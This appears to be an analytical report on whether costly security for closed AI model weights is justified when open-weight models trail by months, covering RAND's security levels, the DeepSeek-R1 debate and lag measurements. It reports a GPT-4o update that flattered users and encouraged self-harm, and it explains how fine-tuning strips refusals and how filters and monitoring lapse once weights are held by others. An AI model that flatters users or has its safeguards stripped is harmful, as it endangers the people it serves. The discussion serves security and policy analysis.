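# Near-frontier open-weight models and the marginal value of stealing closed model weights

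## Model weights, open release and the argument about theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a model's weights, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep theirs secret and spend heavily on guarding them, partly to protect a large investment and partly because a stolen copy could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. The best models with published weights are now a matter of months behind the best publicly available models with secret weights. This makes the benefit of guarding weights less obvious, since a would-be thief can already download a model that is nearly as good for free.

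### What a thief gets with the weights

Strictly speaking, weights are only some of the numbers a model learns. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "parameters" for all of them, including weights and biases ("bias" here is a mathematical term unrelated to prejudice). Most people use "weights" to mean all the parameters, and so does *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of how developers could protect them.

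Training is the main expense in building a leading model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day. Training produces a file of weights, which RAND estimated to be terabytes in size for GPT-4. A few consumer hard drives can hold that much data, but defenders can watch for a transfer that large.

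A thief who has the file needs comparatively little else. RAND names only two things, the computing power to run the finished model, which is called inference, and the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training fills in the numbers. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know. A thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

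Not everyone can run a frontier model, even when the price per word is low. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models itself, produced the framework together. The same limit applies to a stolen model of the same size. A criminal with one gaming computer could benefit from several terabytes of weights only by selling them or renting the machines to run them.

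A working system also needs software that is not in the weights file. Serving software spreads the model over many chips and divides those chips among requests. A harness is the program around the model that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through a task in steps. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), classes good serving methods and harnesses as know-how in their own right, because they make a finished model cheaper to run or better without retraining. A thief who takes only the weights has to find or build substitutes for the serving software and the harness.

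Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research, but mostly does not gain the ability to build the next one. That would take the training methods, plus the chips, data and engineers to apply them, though a close look at the weights can reveal some of the methods. So the stolen model becomes outdated as newer ones come out.

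### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model's weights stay with the developer. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but strictly, an open-source model requires the release of more than the weights, including the source code and the training data, and people still disagree about exactly which parts. The difference between "open-weight" and "open source" matters little for theft, since the weights alone are enough to run the model.

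The developer of a closed model controls the servers it runs on, and so has a good deal of power over how people use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual safeguards against misuse. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and use filters to catch dangerous questions and answers. They also check who their customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and ban people who break the rules.

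Almost none of these safeguards survive once somebody else has the weights. Monitoring and account bans stop at once because requests no longer pass through the developer's servers. Filters are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them switched off. Trained refusals last a little longer because they are part of the weights, but fine-tuning (further training on additional data) can change them. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Other people remove the refusals on purpose, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models modified in this way. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at most make the job tedious and expensive.

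One partial way round this is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering sharply reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and one on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in which it did not work. Filtering looks harder still for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

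A developer also cannot take back an open release. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI fixed this by restoring the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

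Developers have good reasons to publish weights anyway. Outsiders can audit an open-weight model for flaws, and some safety research requires direct access to the parameters. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and a small team can adapt one to a language that big developers neglect. Tse and colleagues also see a benefit in spreading the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few firms and countries.

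Once a closed model is stolen, its developer cannot filter or monitor its use, or recall it, much like a published model. The difference is how many people have it. A spy agency would probably keep its copy to itself, but a vandal might post it online, which would make it an open-weight model without the developer's consent. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked permanently. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

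### RAND's attackers and security levels

How hard it is to steal weights depends on who is trying. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees to an armed break-in. The experts then judged how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each able to do everything the weaker ones can. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes. For example, a system is at SL3 if it can probably hold off attackers up to OC3.

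| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Level meant to stop it | Example of what the level should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | A hobbyist trying the same trick on thousands of companies |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 | A disgruntled researcher copying the weights on the way out |
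| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them | SL4 | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | One of the few thefts that a leading power wants most |

RAND puts criminal gangs and unhappy employees together in the OC3 row because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the two have little in common. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

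The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice that any careful technology company would follow, such as updating software promptly, using strong authentication, and storing weights only on servers and never on laptops. At SL3 the developer gives fewer people access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. RAND also calls for independent layers of security in case one fails, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

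The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. They describe a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one for which somebody "could plausibly" make that claim. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses the label and draws on American government rules for secure facilities, shielded rooms and cryptographic equipment.

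RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a lot about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This matters for any argument about cost, because the effort rises steeply with each level and the experts agreed least about the benefits of the most expensive measures.

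RAND leaves it to developers and governments to decide which models need which security level. It says one thing they should consider is "whether comparable capabilities are already available through other means". It also says that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. Few people would dispute that, but the case of a closed model with a published near-equivalent is harder.

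### The argument in five premises

The argument against costly security rests on the distinction between total and marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if equally dangerous ones are already available. Likewise, the marginal value of a theft is what a given thief could do with the stolen weights beyond what he could do with freely available models and any other substitutes, lawful or not. The argument is that this marginal value is small.

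1. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. The relevant evidence is how both kinds score on the same tests, and the dates on which they first reached a given score.
2. The same holds for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. This calls for specialised tests, including some on open-weight models whose safeguards the testers have first removed.
3. Free weights serve a thief nearly as well as stolen ones. Comparisons of complete working systems bear on this, as do records of which models real attackers choose.
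4. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, supplies much of the rest. Here one can look at experiments with models trained in this way, and at developers' reports of people harvesting outputs on a large scale.
5. A lead of months is worth little. What counts is how quickly attackers can exploit a new capability, and how long defenders need to prepare for it.

Therefore theft adds little to what thieves already have, and costly security for closed weights is poorly justified.

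If one premise fails, another can sometimes still support the conclusion. For example, if stolen weights turn out to be clearly better than free ones, premise 3 fails, but the conclusion might still hold if premise 5 is true, because the thief's advantage would run out within months. Premise 4 is complicated by the fact that RAND lists distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model's weights. Developers may try to stop this leak, and if they succeed, stealing the weights becomes more attractive again.

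The conclusion is also fairly narrow. It applies to the expensive measures at the upper security levels and hardly affects SL1 and SL2, which a company would want anyway to protect its email and payroll. It is also mainly about danger to the public. RAND gives developers a commercial reason to guard their weights as well, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may want to keep it from competitors even if its theft would not increase that danger.

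## DeepSeek-R1 and the early debate over guarding weights

This argument reached a wide audience in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's main reasoning model. Within days, some writers concluded that guarding weights no longer had much point. Several critics agreed with them that rivals would keep catching up, but drew different conclusions from it.

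### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI developer that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1, the previous September, but kept its weights and method secret. DeepSeek's release notice (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Dean Ball (2025), then a researcher at George Mason University, broadly agreed, writing in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that R1 matched o1 or came close on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and competitive programming.

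DeepSeek also published much of its method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with V3, a general language model it had released a month earlier, and trained it on thousands of examples of step-by-step reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Further rounds of training improved the model's writing and general helpfulness.

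DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also let people train other models on R1's outputs, and published six smaller models it had trained this way. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1's output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's.

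The most widely repeated number was a training cost of under $6 million, which comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and applies to V3, not R1. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours of processing time on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. This covers only the final, successful run. Charles Mok points out in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that DeepSeek left out its earlier research and experiments and the cost of buying chips.

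Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which also sells closed models, tried to put DeepSeek's training cost in context in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion, and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. So DeepSeek had trained a good model cheaply, but American companies had not been spending billions on each of theirs.

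The argument about theft depends heavily on which number one uses. RAND's scale allows up to $10 million for a routine operation by a leading state's spies. Spending that much to steal a model seems hard to justify if a rival can train an equivalent one for $6 million, but theft seems far cheaper than training if the rival first needs $1 billion worth of chips. The true figure lies somewhere in between, since a company can use the same chips for many models.

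Investors reacted more strongly than politicians. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January, by Mok's account, and regained part of that the next day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" but welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. The Cipher Brief reported that the National Security Council was reviewing the implications and that the US Navy had told its members not to use DeepSeek's technology. Much of the policy debate was about whether export controls on chips had failed, and weight security got less attention.

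### The case against guarding weights

Ten days after R1 came out, the security specialist Alec Muffett disputed RAND's claim in *Securing AI Model Weights* that protecting frontier models would become more important as they became more capable. In a blog post titled *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, he argued that it would become less important. Muffett, who began working with large computer systems in 1985, wrote that people of his age had seen this happen two or three times before.

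Muffett's main precedent is Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T provided it under strict legal conditions, which people largely ignored. They shared and hoarded copies, and having one brought some influence. This lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux became a credible replacement. Linux worked much like Unix, but anyone could read and use its code. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out. Muffett also lists the attempts to control cryptography and the copying of music and films, without discussing them in detail. He thinks RAND's advice is sound for something like a company's personnel database but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights.

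The Unix story is more about substitution than theft. Linux's programmers wrote their own code instead of copying AT&T's, and once their system was good enough, AT&T's secrets lost their value. R1 seemed to devalue o1's secrets in the same way. But Linux took about twenty years to arrive, and by Muffett's own account a copy of the Unix source was worth having in the meantime.

Copied music is a weaker precedent because a listener has to receive a song to hear it and can then pass it on, whereas the user of a closed model receives only its answers. Muffett also argues that companies and countries outcompete others by sharing their work and moving faster. Even if he is right, that does not address RAND's other worry, that somebody might use stolen weights to do harm.

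The economics writer Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion on his blog, Noahpinion. He was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued in 2024 that American developers must lock down their weights and algorithms, or China would steal them and catch up. Smith thought DeepSeek had shown that this plan had already failed, because Chinese companies could devise algorithms about as good as the American ones and could also learn from the outputs of American models. He also thought secrecy might lose America the race with China, since researchers who share their findings tend to progress faster than those who hoard them.

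Smith made one exception, allowing that secrecy could conceivably give the United States "a critical brief advantage" if American companies happened to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before Chinese ones. That is a large concession, because Aschenbrenner was worried about this very case.

Neither Muffett's argument nor Smith's depended on DeepSeek being exceptional. Smith's is stronger if it was not, because then many other companies could do the same. If any skilled team with enough chips can match a leading model within months, and at least one such team always publishes its weights, then a thief gains a head start of a few months at most, while the developer pays for security continuously and may slow its own research. This is a serious argument, but it depends on both assumptions continuing to hold.

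### Brundage's reply

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, accepted many of these factual claims. He wrote in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* on 2 February 2025 that competitors had typically matched each of OpenAI's advances within months and for much less money. He concluded that there was "no secret ingredient that the US can protect forever".

Brundage still thought weights were worth guarding, and explained why in another essay, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He published it on 11 March 2025, seven weeks after R1 and soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model. By "security doomers" he means people who think nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. The essay mainly answers them, and addresses R1 as one objection.

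Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, agrees with these people that security is difficult and expensive, and that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company in that position could not accept a measure that slowed its research by half. But he argues that some AI systems, a few and not all, will need very strong protection, and that their weights are the most practical part to protect.

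He then takes up the objection that DeepSeek had copied o1 for a few million dollars. He replies that the full cost was much higher, and that even if it had not been, the objection would not apply to later models. GPT-4.5 had certainly cost far more than DeepSeek's models, and he expected it to be far more capable once OpenAI gave it large-scale o1-style training. DeepSeek would eventually have to spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a single training run. By then, he thought, American companies would be further ahead if the export controls on chips stayed in place. He also expected that training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that reportedly cost its attackers around a billion dollars, so that even a theft on that scale could be cheaper than training.

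Cost is an imperfect guide, though, because a thief has little reason to care what the developer spent if he can download something equivalent three months later. This problem doesn't affect two of Brundage's other examples, models trained on very sensitive data and models that perform very sensitive tasks. A military model that has learned from classified documents has no public equivalent, however good the free models are at everything else.

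Brundage next argues that protecting weights is feasible. Like RAND, he points out that the file is so large that limits on outgoing data would hinder a thief. Very few people need the file itself, since customers and most researchers can use and even fine-tune the model through an API. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which billions of people rely on but hardly anyone handles. In his sketch of a secure data centre, several people must approve any transfer of weights, equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only the expected kinds of traffic, and well-funded testers keep trying to break in.

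Brundage was relying partly on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. He said nobody had made it work for models as large as the ones companies sell, or tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers. He wanted governments and companies to share the cost of developing it, so that no single company would fall behind by paying for it alone.

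Brundage was much less hopeful about protecting algorithmic ideas. A researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two, so he expected most of them to be too costly to protect. But he thought the ideas mattered only because people with enough chips could use them to make better weights or get more out of the weights they had. A company could therefore lose many of its ideas and still protect something valuable.

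This is a good reason to concentrate on weights, but it does not fully answer Muffett and Smith. On the usual account, DeepSeek reached o1's level through ideas and engineering, so even perfect security for o1's weights would not have prevented R1. Guarding weights stops others from getting the model now, but a rival could still build a similar one later.

Brundage's best point is about timing. He says that whether some weights are worth protecting "is separate from whether we should build the technologies" to protect others. If the measures for SL5 take years to develop, as RAND expected, a company that waits until it has a model obviously worth stealing will be too late to protect it. This is a strong reason to do the research now, but a much weaker reason to run every current chatbot at the highest level of security.

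He also suggests a useful target: making stealing weights much more expensive than re-creating them. If re-creation is cheap, as Muffett and Smith believed, the target is easier to reach, which would justify somewhat less security but not none. The target suits rivals and states better than criminals, who cannot afford to re-create a frontier model.

### How much one reproduction proves

Ball, Amodei and the RAND researchers who wrote about R1 were mainly interested in chips, but some of what they said also applies to theft. Ball thought the method behind o1 was fairly simple and that DeepSeek's researchers only had to discover it. Discovery, he wrote, "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". That supports Muffett and Smith. But Ball also pointed out that by the time DeepSeek caught up with o1, OpenAI had already announced its successor, o3, and expected to release it within about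 a month.

Ball did not think that o1 or R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks, though he expected that this might change. If he was right, R1 was a low-stakes test of the argument, because a thief could not have done much harm with either model. Stealing o1 in late 2024 would have let him do little harm that he could not have done with R1 a few months later.

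He also argued that a country benefits from AI mainly by serving it to millions of people, not from the existence of a particular model. By that reasoning, stolen weights would be of limited use to a state that was short of chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, and Sihao Huang qualified this in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, writing that a chip shortage would be a serious obstacle to something like mass surveillance but would matter less for applications with a single user. A small hacking unit with a stolen model seems closer to the second case.

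Amodei gave the clearest reason to doubt that DeepSeek's success would repeat itself. He argued that developers had only just started using reinforcement learning for reasoning and were still spending little on it, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore catch up cheaply. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would soon pass as everybody spent more. He did not discuss weight theft in the essay, but if he was right, building an equivalent model would become harder, which would make stealing one more tempting. He was not a neutral observer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter controls on chips.

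Heim also wrote about R1 with his RAND colleague Ashley Lin in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025). They note that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for twelve years, which makes eighteen halvings, or a reduction of about 262,000 times. These gains let a follower reach an old level of performance with fewer chips, and let a leader with the same chips go further. Heim and Huang call these the "access effect" and the "performance effect". If both continue, every level of capability eventually takes little computing power to reach, but the leaders always have a newer one that others lack. Lin and Heim conceded that America's advantage in algorithms had weakened for the time being.

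R1 was therefore good evidence that other companies could soon match a secret model. It was much weaker evidence that they could match the next one, because DeepSeek had caught up at an unusually easy time. It also provided little evidence about what a thief could do with stolen weights in the months before a match appeared. And a matching model only makes stolen weights less useful to a thief if its own weights are published. If DeepSeek had kept R1's weights to itself, OpenAI would still have had just as strong a rival, but a criminal would have been no better off.

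The inference also assumes that DeepSeek did not steal what it needed. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* judged theft of weights unlikely because there were no secondary signs of it, but could not rule it out. Just Security recounts a separate accusation by the White House adviser David Sacks, who said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

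Although DeepSeek published its weights and much of its method, it seems to have wanted to keep some things secret, at least for a while. Zvi's March 2025 newsletter *AI #108* discusses press reports that the company's leaders were worried about leaks and had told employees not to talk about their work with outsiders. They may have done this partly to get credit for being first.

Covino and Delaney drew the opposite lesson from R1, arguing in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that a thin American lead was all the more reason to protect it. They worried most about models that companies develop and use internally before release. Heim and Huang had likewise warned that comparisons of public models give an incomplete picture, because the leading American companies keep their best capabilities private. R1 was a free substitute for o1, which anyone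 could already pay to use, but not necessarily for whatever OpenAI had not yet released.

### The predictions in late 2026

Nearly two years later, Brundage's and Smith's expectation that rivals would keep catching up has held up well. Amodei predicted that it would soon stop being possible for several companies to make good reasoning models, but several still do, and some publish the weights. Muffett was right that openness would be an opportunity for China, whose developers now publish the best open-weight models. But openness has not won as he and Smith expected, since the strongest publicly available models are still closed and American.

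Brundage's forecast of billion-dollar training runs is harder to check, because developers rarely say what a single run cost. Ball's reassurance about dangerous uses is out of date, as he suspected it would be. The warnings about internal models look more justified than they did in early 2025. The leading American developers now have models stronger than any they have released, and a thief who broke into one of these companies would probably target those.

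## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The argument against costly security starts from the premise that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. How far behind they are can be measured in time or in test scores. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference in test score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. Both are normally measured against the public frontier, meaning the best closed models that outsiders can use.

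### Why the lag changes from day to day

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates an open-weight model's lag as $D - T$, where $D$ is the model's release date and $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models released years apart. The lag was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score that high. When Raschka repeated the calculation on 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without anyone publishing better weights.

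This happens after every release. $T$ depends only on the score of the best open-weight model, so it does not change until a better one appears. Until then the lag grows by a day each day, and it drops suddenly when the better model is released. Suppose developers published a new leading open-weight model every 90 days, and each was 64 days behind on arrival. The lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before the next release, and would average 109. The lag is therefore shortest on release day, and somebody choosing between downloading and stealing on any other day faces a longer one.

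The two figures are easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says Kimi reached the American model's level "within 93 days", but it took 64 days, or 52 counting from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi.

The score gap is even less steady, because a release on either side changes it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other main scale, the Intelligence Index, when the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to cut the gap from 12 points to 3. The 12-point gap reflected two months in which American companies released a series of flagship models while Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic then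 released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after Kimi's weights appeared. By 4 December, EconoTimes put the gap at 11 to 12 points, about where it had been in October.

The score gap depends on both the time lag and how fast closed models improve. On the Progress Index, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on 3 December, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models had gained those 31 points in about 93 days, or one point every three days. If they had improved twice as fast, the same lag would have meant a gap of about 62 points. So the difference in what the models can do can grow even if the lag stays at three or four months.

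American open-weight models are further behind than Chinese ones. The best American one in December was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323. Raschka found it 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days two days later, with a score gap of 45 points. The longer lag matters a good deal to companies and governments that will not use Chinese models, but it matters less for the value of theft, since a thief can download Kimi as easily as Ergo.

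Raschka's earlier figures don't show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in 2026.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has estimated the lag several times since 2024. Its recent estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests into one scale. No single test would cover enough years, because models improve until nearly all of them get almost everything right. Epoch uses models that took several of the tests to work out how hard each one is relative to the others, according to its *Overview*.

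The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners sometimes have to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability $C$, and each test has a difficulty $d$ and a slope $a$. A model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the expected score rises around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from test scores alone, and gives each estimate a range of uncertainty. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

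An 8-point gap on this index can be a modest advantage on one test and a large one on another. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a shallow slope of 0.08. If the weaker model should get 50% on it, the formula gives the stronger one about 65%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steeper slope of 0.21, so the stronger model should get about 84% if the weaker one should get 50%.

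Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in 2024, before it had this index. In October 2025, it used the index to estimate an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and an average score gap of 7 points. Much of the drop must come from the new method rather than from open models catching up, because the October average goes back to January 2023 and so includes the period of the earlier estimate. The lag also varied widely. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024.

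In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since the start of the year, and a score gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). This time, for each date from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average covers every day, not only release days, so it includes the growth in the lag between releases. The increase since the October estimate is well within the margin of error.

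The estimated lag depends heavily on the definition of "not significantly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled test scores, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. If Epoch had required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months.

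For example, Epoch gave 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026. That was more than GPT-5's 150 but less than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind when it came out. But Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap almost entirely, so the two could easily count as level under its rule, which would make the lag shorter. Six months is the better figure to compare with Raschka's, since he also requires an open-weight model to reach the closed model's score.

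### Other tests give other answers

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It fits trends to results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. By Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, so the decimals deserve little weight.

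These numbers imply two different lags. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, which took closed models 4.4 months. Open-weight models, at their faster pace, would make the same gain in about three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, calls the first lag backward-looking, since it measures how long ago closed models were where open-weight models are today. It calls the second forward-looking, since it measures how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. Raschka's and Epoch's figures are backward-looking, because nobody yet knows when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2.

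A thief would care more about the forward-looking lag, the time he would have to wait for a free equivalent of the model he steals today. If open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones, as in Mozilla's figures, this lag is shorter than the published one and would keep shrinking. At the doubling times in those figures, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

Projections like this depend heavily on the choice of test. In mid-2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, looked at a popular chart of the lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extending the trend line brought it to zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin (2026) used that date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, but did not believe the projection. He repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial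 Analysis's measures and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other measures the lag had grown somewhat.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using the same tests for every period. People design a test to separate the models of their own time, they argue, and developers then raise their scores until it no longer does. Applying new tests to old models is no better. yaroslavvb used a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index for models going back to 2023 and had to leave out Solar Mini because it scored above several models that had been stronger at the time. The scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that their order was partly noise.

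Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose separate tests for each. They then measure how long open-weight developers took to match the closed model that began the era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, as rivals work out the leader's advances, partly through distillation.

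Their objection to using one set of tests is sound, but their evidence for the halving is weaker. It rests on three eras, and they chose both the starting points and the tests. They also measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, which closed competitors may have passed long before then. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. R1 shows how much the choice of tests matters. By Raschka's figures, it had caught up with o1-preview after 130 days, but by theirs it was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

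Epoch's index partly answers the objection, because it can link tests from different periods even if no single test was given to every model. But it assumes that a single number can sum up a model's capability, and in practice the lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The lag also depends on the user's hardware. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year or less, which is the more relevant comparison for someone who cannot run the largest open-weight models.

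### Tuned scores, real work and poor set-ups

Developers can raise a model's score on a well-known test without making it much better at anything else, for instance by training it on very similar tasks. If developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed ones, the published lags are shorter than the real ones.

*How far behind are open models?* contains the best evidence that open-weight models trail closed ones. It covers 17 tests, nine public and eight with private questions. For each test, the analysts set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. In 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards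 on both kinds of test.

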